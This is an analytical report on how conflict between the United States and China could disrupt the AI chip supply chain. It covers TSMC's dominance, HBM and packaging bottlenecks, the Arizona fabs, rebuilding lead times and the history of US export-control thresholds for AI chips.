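# How conflict between the United States and China could change the supply of AI compute

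## How AI chips are made and what a conflict could interrupt

Developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic these models need. The computing capacity of these chips, called AI compute, is the most important physical input to AI development. American companies design most AI chips, with Nvidia well ahead of the rest. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its own territory. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and China dominates the refining of several minerals that chipmakers use.

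A conflict between the United States and China could affect the number of AI chips in the world and frontier training, which is the training of the most capable models of the day. The effect would depend largely on which part of the production chain the conflict interrupted and for how long.

### From design to data centre

Engineers at Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon design an accelerator by laying out a circuit of billions of transistors and checking it in simulation with electronic design automation software. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as the main suppliers of this software and lists design among the particular strengths of the United States. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, date the first shipments of Nvidia's A100, H100 and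 B200 to June 2020, late 2022 and late 2024, or about two years per generation. Fighting in East Asia would hardly affect design work directly, but a design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip.

Such a factory, called a fab, makes chips on silicon discs and needs complete lines of specialised machines. The hardest machine to replace uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells it. The machine makes this light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, 60,000 times a second in the latest light sources, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. The mirrors that carry the light have more than 100 layers, because almost every material absorbs EUV. ASML can raise output only gradually because it relies on suppliers such as the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.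 ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026 and planned to add 30 per cent for 2027. Its chief executive told analysts that ASML was already taking many orders for 2028 and some customers wanted to order for 2029 or 2030. Intel expects to need 250 engineers and six months to assemble the newest type of EUV machine on site, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The remaining tools come mainly from the United States (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA) and Japan (Tokyo Electron), and a fab cannot substitute one essential class of machine for another.

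TSMC turns blank wafers into logic wafers, which hold the dies that do the computing. AI accelerators need leading-edge chips, which are made with the most advanced manufacturing processes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of these chips. Japanese firms supply many of the blank wafers and photoresists (light-sensitive coatings that take the pattern), and some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Finishing a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, with up to 1,400 steps, according to the trade publication EMSNow. Advanced chips take longer mostly because they have more layers. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, counts about 100 mask layers in a 5-nanometre chip, compared with 40 to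 50 in a 28-nanometre chip.

Meanwhile, memory makers build high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. Most of it comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. They ship it to TSMC, which joins the processor and HBM into one unit. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Epoch AI assumes that testing and cutting up the wafer takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, final assembly and tests then take about eight weeks. Packaging cannot begin without HBM, so a missing shipment from South Korea would delay processors that had already left the fab. With the weeks in the fab included, these estimates add up to 23 to 32 weeks, or five to seven months, from blank wafer to finished accelerator.

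Contract manufacturers then mount the accelerators on boards and build them into servers. The big ones, such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, are Taiwanese, but *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) places this work in the United States and Mexico as well as Asia, and notes that this part of the chain is much harder to trace. The last step is installation, where Marciniak points out that a shortage of switches, power equipment or cooling can leave delivered chips idle. When everything is available, installation can be quick. Two Amazon campuses that serve the AI company Anthropic went from 750,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in June 2025 to about 1.3 million in January 2026, You and colleagues estimate.

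Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated the layers of this chain are with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index adds up the squares of all suppliers' market shares in per cent, so a market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a firm with 90 per cent of a market contributes 8,100. Cloud computing scores 1,410, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000. Akimitsu argues that the danger lies in losing a highly concentrated input altogether, and that a rise in its price matters little because the input is only a small part of the final product's cost. The argument is persuasive for a conflict, but the index does not measure how soon a substitute could arrive. That depends on stocks, how long customers need to approve a new supplier, and how long construction takes. A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer,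 according to CNAS.

The steps also differ in how much capacity could be shifted to AI from other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. If a conflict destroyed only some fabs, governments or the highest bidder could in principle shift the surviving wafer capacity from phones to AI. Packaging and HBM have almost no capacity left to shift. Shifting wafer capacity would also be harder than the 12 per cent figure suggests because, according to CNAS, TSMC's most advanced lines are full and much of their output is committed under long contracts.

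### Installed stock and new supply

The world's AI chips consist of an installed stock, which already runs in data centres, and new supply, which manufacturers add in a given period. A conflict in East Asia mainly threatens new supply. Unlike oil, chips are not used up when they are used. A data centre in Texas would still train and serve models the day after TSMC's last shipment, provided it had electricity, cooling, a network and some spare parts.

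AI chips typically last three to six years, according to You et al. Developers stop using them for frontier training before they wear out. Epoch AI found that, for leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. However, better chips kept arriving during that period. If they stopped arriving, owners would presumably keep old ones longer, and milder shortages already encourage this. CNAS reports that Meta plans to extend the life of some older data centres because it cannot get new servers fast enough, and that an H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than several years earlier.

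If a conflict halted the supply of new AI chips, existing chips would keep running, but the world's total computing power would stop growing. The computing power of the AI chips that companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If this rate holds steady and no chips retire, the total stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, and chips less than a year old make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60 per cent, of it. A twelve-month halt in all new supply would therefore leave the world with 40 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had at the end of the year. Any real interruption would be less simple than this.

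A halt in chip production would not affect data centres immediately. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator goes on sale, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. If fabs stopped but packaging continued, new accelerators would keep appearing for roughly that long. If packaging stopped too, buyers could draw only on finished chips and servers. In January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, at cost and across all its products, including $8.8 billion of finished goods and $8.8 billion of work in process. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 per cent of the unfinished chips had reached the packaging stage, but buyers could not get these if they were in a Taiwanese plant that was unable to complete or ship them.

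Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts measure both stock and supply in H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a chip's rated speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. One H100e is about 1.5 Trainium2 chips, so the 1.3 million Trainium2 chips on the two Amazon campuses come to about 870,000 H100e. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, which can make a large difference when running models for users. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year when rated compute grew 2.6-fold.

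### Three uses for the same chips

AI companies use their chips to train new models, run experiments that improve the next generation, and run finished models for customers, which is called inference. When chips are short, these uses compete. According to CNAS, companies can then tighten limits on customers, raise prices, do less research, or offer smaller models or a worse product. Anthropic, for instance, tightened its usage limits at peak hours in 2026.

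This competition means that frontier training might keep growing for a while after the total stock of chips stops growing. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for 40 per cent of the growth in training compute, better chips for about 27 per cent and longer training runs for about 33 per cent. If supply halted, a company could not get better chips, but at first it could still use more chips for a single training run by taking them away from its customers or its experiments. It could also let the run go on for longer. Both options have limits, and diverting chips would reduce the inference revenue that pays for chips or slow the experiments that produce the methods the next model needs.

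### Five scenarios

The possible conflicts differ in which steps of the chain they interrupt. The table sets out five, in rough order of severity.

| Scenario | What happens | Steps that it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Continued truce | Export controls stay, with adjustments, and neither side cuts off supplies | None worldwide; US and allied controls limit the chips, HBM and tools that reach China |
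| Technology and trade rupture | Both sides cut off chips, equipment and minerals, without military force | For China: design software, tools, HBM and finished chips. For everyone else: refined minerals from China |
| Quarantine or blockade | China restricts shipping to Taiwan, with its coast guard (quarantine) or by military force (blockade) | Transport of materials, fuel and HBM into Taiwan, and of chips and servers out of it |
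| War over Taiwan | Strikes or an invasion stop Taiwan's chip production | Wafer fabrication, packaging and server assembly in Taiwan |
| Wider regional war | Fighting also hits chipmaking or data centres in Japan, South Korea or the United States | Also Japanese materials and tools, South Korean HBM, fabs outside Taiwan, and the installed stock |

If the truce continues, fab capacity limits how many AI chips the world makes, and policy mainly affects who gets them. US licensing rules, which are based largely on a chip's rated speed, account for most of that effect.

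A rupture would also affect supplies further up the chain. China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal that chipmakers use, and Akimitsu's index for it is close to 9,800. Fabs in Taiwan would keep running as long as stocks and other sources of such minerals lasted. China would rely more on the separate manufacturing chain behind Huawei's Ascend accelerators. That chain is not wholly independent. Until recent controls tightened, Huawei relied on logic dies from TSMC and on imported HBM, according to You and colleagues. A rupture could also end remote access, in which a company rents computing power on chips in another country. Chinese developers would then lose the use of some working chips that are already installed.

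A blockade and a war could affect buyers of AI chips in much the same way in the first months, when deliveries from Taiwan dry up. Recovery would be faster after a blockade because the fabs would still be standing. If power and materials returned, new wafers could become accelerators in the usual five to seven months, plus the time needed to restart production. If a war wrecked the fabs, each replacement would take two to four years to build, and chipmakers would have to queue for ASML's lithography machines. Intermediate cases are also possible, such as a quarantine that lets some cargo through, or strikes that damage the power grid but miss the fabs. One scenario can also turn into another within weeks.

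Taiwan's output could stop in either kind of war, but only the wider regional war could also destroy the South Korean memory plants or Japanese suppliers that a replacement would depend on. The wider war is also the only scenario defined to include physical damage to data centres, and so to chips already in use.

### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has yet fought a war over leading-edge chip plants, so the evidence is indirect. The firmest is production data, which Epoch AI compiles from company revenues and customs records. These data show roughly what exists and where, with wide margins of error because most companies do not disclose how many chips they sell. The export controls provide several years of evidence on a partial cut-off in peacetime. Accidents and other wars show how chipmakers cope when they lose a material or a plant. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examines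 a recent case, the near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz that year. War games explore what commanders might attack, under rules the games' designers chose. Economists estimate how a loss of chips would affect other industries, as in the input-output study of a Taiwan shock in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collection, and their results depend heavily on how easily firms can find substitutes. Models of AI progress estimate how far capability growth would slow if compute grew more slowly, but they extrapolate from years when compute grew quickly. Forecasters estimate how likely the scenarios are, but they have very few past cases to check their judgement against.

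## Where AI chips are produced and how fast production could move

Estimates of the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips cluster around 90 per cent, although they do not all measure the same thing. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* states that about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips are made in Taiwan. Akimitsu lists 92 per cent among market figures for 2025 but cites a publication from 2021, and Taipei Times (2021) printed the same number in June of that year. The 92 per cent figure therefore predates TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre chips and production at its first advanced fab in the United States. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, gives Taiwan over 78 per cent of the whole foundry market, which covers all chips, including older types, that one company makes to another's design.

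The world depends on TSMC for nearly all its AI chips. TSMC makes all of Nvidia's top graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of accelerator Nvidia sells, according to Haver Analytics. The Chinese company SMIC makes accelerators for Huawei, but these provide only a small part of the world's AI compute. Taiwan's share of production is slightly smaller than TSMC's, because TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona.

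TSMC does not say how many AI chips it makes, so analysts work backwards from its revenue. In the fourth quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. Epoch AI divides this by an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer to get 400,000 wafers, then by TSMC's assumed 90 per cent share of capacity to get about 445,000 for the world. Because Epoch AI assumes this share, which it varies between 85 and 95 per cent, the result does not independently confirm Taiwan's dominance. The TSMC wafer count looks sound, since SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated 385,000 for the same quarter. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) gives a capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month for the second quarter of 2026, which is consistent with rapid expansion.

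Most of those wafers come from the Fab 18 complex in southern Taiwan, which TechNode describes as TSMC's main base for 3-nanometre production.

### How the concentration index works

HBM scores 4,174 on Akimitsu's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. SK Hynix, the largest supplier, has about 57 per cent of the market and contributes 3,249 (57²). Samsung and Micron share the remaining 43 per cent and contribute the other 925, and the only whole-number split that fits is 22 and 21. A market of about 2.4 equal-sized firms would have the same score (10,000 divided by 4,174). American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Design software, where three firms hold 74 per cent of the market, also exceeds that threshold, at 2,030.

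Akimitsu squares only the shares of suppliers named in the source, so each index is a lower bound. For advanced packaging the effect is small. TSMC holds 90 per cent of the market, and if a single rival held the other 10 per cent, the index would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200. For several steps, Akimitsu gives the combined share of the leading firms but no index. Five firms supply 90 per cent of silicon wafers, and five supply 70 per cent of fab equipment.

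Most of these shares are calculated by company rather than by location, which matters more for a study of conflict because a war stops production in particular places. The index can therefore understate the risk. The two South Korean suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, together hold 78 or 79 per cent of the HBM market, and a war on the Korean peninsula could stop both. Counting them as one supplier raises the index to about 6,600. The index can also overstate dependence on one place. When TSMC opens a packaging plant in Arizona, buyers will depend less on Taiwan, but the index for packaging will stay at 8,100 because the owner is the same.

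The score also depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu argues that each step is so specific that users cannot replace it with an alternative. This is convincing for EUV machines but less so for packaging. CoWoS is TSMC's own packaging technology, so TSMC necessarily dominates any market defined by it, and Intel sells an alternative that some AI chip designers have begun to use.

### What limited output in 2025 and 2026

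A concentrated production step does not necessarily limit output. Epoch AI found that packaging and HBM limited AI chip production in 2025, while logic wafers did not. It compared what four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used with what factories supplied. To estimate what the designers used, it estimated how many chips of each type they had made from sales and inventories. It then used each chip's specifications and typical failure rates to calculate the wafers, packaging capacity and memory required, and assigned these to the quarter in which factories probably used them.

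The quarterly results show that the bottleneck moved from CoWoS packaging to HBM. The four designers used 98 to 99 per cent of CoWoS capacity around the turn of 2025. Their share fell to between 83 and 86 per cent for the rest of the year as TSMC raised capacity from about 39,000 to about 66,000 wafers a month. Their share of HBM rose from roughly two thirds in 2024 to 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. One reason was that newer chips carry much more memory. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in an H100. Another reason was that American export controls reduced China's HBM purchases from December 2024 onwards. By 2025, HBM made up 60 per cent of what the four designers spent on components.

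The CoWoS figures are more informative than the HBM figures because Epoch AI compares CoWoS use with capacity, so a lower share suggests some slack. It compares HBM use with sales, and since few other products need HBM, AI designers would account for most sales even if memory makers had spare capacity. Better evidence of an HBM shortage is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year. By contrast, the four designers had plenty of room to buy more logic wafers. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined.

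That room shrank in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, describes TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity as one of the biggest constraints on AI. The main accelerator families, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, are all moving to 3-nanometre processes in the same year. In the analysis's model, AI's share of 3-nanometre output rises from just under 60 per cent in 2026 to 86 per cent in 2027. These shares are much higher than Epoch AI's 10 to 12 per cent for 2025, partly because they leave out TSMC's 5-nanometre lines and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. TSMC cannot add machines quickly because it has run out of cleanroom space, and Chiam and colleagues expect it to fall short of demand for two years.

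Analysts disagree about whether packaging is still a bottleneck. Chiam and colleagues judged in March 2026 that it was tight but easing. A month later, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) said CoWoS packaging was still in short supply and expected the shortage to ease slightly by 2027, when TSMC plans to have over 60 per cent more capacity. In October, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that it still could not fully meet demand for CoWoS, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). TSMC has an interest in describing demand as strong, but TrendForce's account supports Wei's statement. Logic wafers, HBM and packaging were probably all scarce in late 2026. If so, losing any of them would reduce output almost at once.

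### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's main site for advanced chips outside Taiwan is its campus in Phoenix, Arizona. The company announced a single $12 billion facility there in 2020. It has since raised the plan to $265 billion for ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). In December 2026, one of the ten fabs was in production.

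| Arizona fab | Process | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | N4 (4-nanometre) | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3-nanometre | Building complete, tools going in; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 (2-nanometre generation) | Under construction; TSMC's target is the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2-nanometre generation | Under construction |
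| Fifth | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December 2026 |

The third fab may start earlier than TSMC's target. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, puts its first contribution in 2028 at the earliest.

TSMC's customers have given some idea of the first fab's output. AMD's chief executive said at the December ceremony that the company had shipped millions of server processors made in Arizona. Apple expected over 100 million chips from the state in 2026, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). Neither number is enough to work out how many wafers the fab can process, because a wafer holds far more small chips than large AI dies. The fab's process would suit AI chips well enough, since Nvidia's B200 and B300 use the same family of processes, and a TSMC executive said in April 2026 that the share of working chips in Arizona was similar to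 that in Taiwan.

However, the first fab's customers still depend on Taiwan. Nvidia and Apple already get chips from Arizona, but TSMC still sends a large part of the output to Taiwan for packaging (정, *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축*, April 2026). An accelerator die from Phoenix that needs CoWoS packaging may therefore cross the Pacific before anyone can use it, and a blockade of Taiwan could make it unavailable even if the Arizona fab were running normally.

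TSMC aims to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029. The plant will be its first advanced packaging plant outside Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to finish its own Arizona plant by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, has also announced a plant in the state. If these dates hold, the United States could turn its own dies into finished accelerators on a commercial scale from about 2028. It would still need HBM, mostly from South Korean companies.

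### Other capacity outside Taiwan

TSMC is also building a 3-nanometre fab in Japan, which it expects to start in 2028, and is considering building in Texas. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) describes a planned $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, for which TSMC wants a property tax reduction. TSMC has also held talks about Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX want to build in Texas. Musk hopes for volume production in the second half of 2028 but says the date is very uncertain. He also wants Terafab to run its own plants, while TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says TSMC would have to operate any fab it took part in, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

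TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad. Of its nearly 20 plants in development, 13 are in Taiwan and five or six are abroad, Observer reports. Plants differ in size, so these counts are only a rough guide to wafer output, but they make a steep fall in Taiwan's share unlikely in the next few years. TSMC also has a financial reason to prefer Taiwan, because it expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years.

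Samsung and Intel come closest to matching TSMC, but TrendForce judges that both are behind it in 3-nanometre production for outside customers. Samsung has won orders for two Tesla chips, AI5 and AI6, which Tesla is also preparing to make at TSMC, and has entered Nvidia's supply chain for data centres. Intel is closer to being a substitute for TSMC in packaging than in chip manufacturing. Chiam and colleagues report that Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's packaging technology, EMIB, to different degrees for their TPU and Trainium chips. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, set 2027 as its target for mass production, so it could not contribute much to supply before then.

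### The investment deal of January 2026

The US government is trying to speed up this shift with tariffs and investment agreements. Under an arrangement announced in January 2026, Taiwanese technology companies are to invest $250 billion directly in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The direct investment covers energy and AI as well as semiconductors, according to AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* (2026). Observers expected TSMC to supply much of it, although the company had not said how much at the time. Adding the $250 billion to TSMC's own $265 billion plan could count some money twice.

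The Trump administration wants domestic production to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, in January 2029. On current schedules, only the first two Arizona fabs, and possibly the third, would be running by then. Taiwan has called moving 40 per cent of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible", according to the Stimson Center. That figure is a share of Taiwanese capacity rather than American demand, so Taiwan's position does not strictly contradict the administration's target.

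The newest processes also reach Arizona late. TSMC began shipping 3-nanometre chips in 2023 and plans to make them in Arizona from 2027. It began 2-nanometre production in Taiwan in late 2025, and the third Arizona fab will follow in 2028 or later. By then, TSMC expects to be making the next generation, A14, in volume. Haver Analytics says that research and pilot production for new processes remain in Taiwan, and concludes that overseas fabs are extensions of Taiwan's production model and cannot replace it. This is persuasive for future generations of chips, but a fab that already runs N4 would not need new research to keep making N4 chips if Taiwan were cut off. It might still need Taiwanese engineers to solve problems and Taiwanese suppliers for parts, and outsiders have little evidence on how long it could manage without them.

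### How long new capacity takes

Epoch AI estimated how long companies wait for different kinds of new compute, to find out whether AI investment would slow as projects grew. It concluded that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the wait. The investment column shows roughly how much compute a single AI lab must be buying before each constraint matters.

| Constraint | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
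|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI bases its half-year estimate for buying GPUs on cases such as Meta's purchase of 10,000 A100s, which took six months. For fab upgrades, it allows 12 to 18 months for ASML and other suppliers to deliver the machines, and the rest of the time for installing them and raising the share of working chips. For new fabs, it adds time for permits and planning to a construction time of about three years in Arizona. It measures from when investors credibly commit to some point between the first chips and full output.

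These are peacetime figures, and some already look too short. Renting is immediate only when chips are available, and when Chiam and colleagues looked for small GPU clusters in early 2026, every specialist cloud company they knew had already committed its capacity. ASML is already taking orders for 2028, so a new buyer of its machines may also wait longer than 18 months. TSMC avoids part of this wait by converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, which reduces its 5-nanometre output.

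The estimate for a new fab fits the Arizona record well. TSMC announced its first fab there in 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024, four to five years later. Pressure from American customers for more chips saved months on the second fab, which was already well under way. In January 2026, TSMC moved the start of mass production there from 2028 to the second half of 2027, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. In October it settled on the third quarter. If the fabs that TSMC added to its plan in July 2026 also take four to five years, they will start production in 2030 or 2031.

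TSMC can build fabs faster in Taiwan than in Arizona. In October 2026 it told investors that it would build another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan and expected volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. It may have prepared the site before the announcement, and it has an established process, experienced builders and nearby suppliers there. But a war would cut off access to Taiwan, so the Arizona record is a better guide to how quickly the industry could rebuild elsewhere.

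A 2021 review that drew on Semiconductor Industry Association figures estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take three years and cost $350 billion, Taipei Times reported. That estimate now looks optimistic, because TSMC's first Arizona fab alone took longer than three years, even with Taiwan's engineers and suppliers fully available.

In a war, governments could waive permits and pay almost any price. Such efforts can speed up construction. The AI company xAI, for example, finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal. But a fab would still have to queue for its machines, and trade restrictions could cause further delays. Observer reports that TSMC has begun to explore equipment with fewer rare-earth parts in case China limits exports, but its talks with suppliers are at an early stage.

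### What buyers could do in an emergency

Market shares also leave open how much output buyers could save by rationing an input, finding another supplier or changing their designs.

Rationing is the quickest of these responses. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips, assuming enough memory and packaging. Memory makers could ration too. If shipments of consumer devices fell by a quarter, the freed wafers would yield about 27 per cent more HBM, provided manufacturers had the equipment to stack it. The ordinary memory those wafers would have produced equals nearly 80 per cent of 2026 HBM demand in bits, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit.

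If Taiwan were cut off, most of the smartphone wafers would be lost too, and governments could ration only what was left. For example, the first Arizona fab, which makes chips for Apple and server processors for AMD, could in principle make Nvidia's 4-nanometre dies instead, without a new design.

Other manufacturers could help, but much more slowly. Designers fit a chip to one manufacturer's process, and TrendForce notes that they finalise most designs one to three years before production. Moving an accelerator from TSMC to Samsung or Intel would mean redesigning much of it, unless the designer had already prepared both versions, as Tesla has. The new manufacturer might also get fewer working chips from each wafer. Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85 per cent of the dies on an advanced wafer usually work, with a lower share for larger dies. A manufacturer at the bottom of that range would need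 1.7 times as many wafers as one at the top to make the same number of chips.

Packaging seems easier to move, and companies have already moved some of it. When Nvidia expected licences to sell H200 chips to China, it had Amkor package them. The H200 uses an older and simpler form of CoWoS packaging than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so this is weaker evidence that packaging for the newest products could be moved.

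In a severe shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Nvidia could return to older chip designs that use less of it. A B300 carries as much HBM as three and a half H100s, so the same supply of memory would be enough for more chips. Those chips would be slower, though, so data centres would need more of them, along with more power and networking, to run the same models.

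## What the US export controls restrict

US export controls limit how many AI chips Chinese companies may buy or rent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS has repeatedly rewritten its AI chip rules since October 2022, often because companies had found a legal way around the previous version.

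### Licences, lists and foreign-made goods

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product, where it is going, who will use it and what for. BIS gives each controlled type of product a classification number, which is 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The requirement still applies after the goods leave the United States, so a company in Singapore may need an American licence to send a server on to Malaysia or to transfer it to another company in Singapore.

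Exports that require a licence may still be allowed. BIS reviews some applications with a presumption of denial, some case by case and some with a presumption of approval. It can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled products.

The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, in most cases with any product under US jurisdiction. BIS added 140 names in December 2024, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, because a listed company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary. After a trade truce with China, it suspended this extension from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

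TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, and BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to some goods made abroad. The rule covers goods that are the direct product of certain American software or technology, and goods from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Leading-edge chips almost always meet this test, since engineers design them with American software and fabs process them on American tools. A separate rule, called *de minimis*, covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. BIS cannot inspect every foreign factory, but it can cut off a company that breaks the rules from American tools and parts, and no leading chipmaker could run for long without them.

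### How BIS measures a chip

The chip rules depend mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS introduced in October 2023 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations in the formula. The bit length is how many binary digits represent each number. Chipmakers already count both operations when they advertise a chip's speed, so TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length.

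Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. When a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the highest. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high that assume the chip can skip half of the calculations, but BIS does not use these.

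| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Just below 2,400 (October 2023) |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Just above 4,800 (October 2022) |
| Nvidia H100, H200 | 989 | About 15,800 | Below 21,000 (January 2026) |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | About 20,900 | Just below 21,000 (January 2026) |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | Above 21,000 (January 2026) |

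Several chips are very close to a limit. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under one, and BIS named the H200 and MI325X as examples of chips that its January 2026 limit would allow.

Like the H100-equivalent, TPP doesn't account for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but much more memory, and the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but faster memory.

### From October 2022 to the opening for the H200

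The first rule, issued in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if it had a processing speed equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell them in China without a licence.

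BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-rate test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. To keep buyers from assembling large systems from many small chips, it also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Somewhat lighter rules applied to a second band of chips, which started at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for denser chips. The H20 fell just outside this band too.

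The October 2023 rule also dealt with purchases through other countries by extending the licence requirement to roughly 40 countries, and to companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

Chinese companies could still import components for their own accelerators, but in December 2024 BIS restricted one of those components, HBM, along with more kinds of chipmaking equipment. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new product entries and eight revised ones. The HBM rule covered memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every type of HBM then in production. It did not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20.

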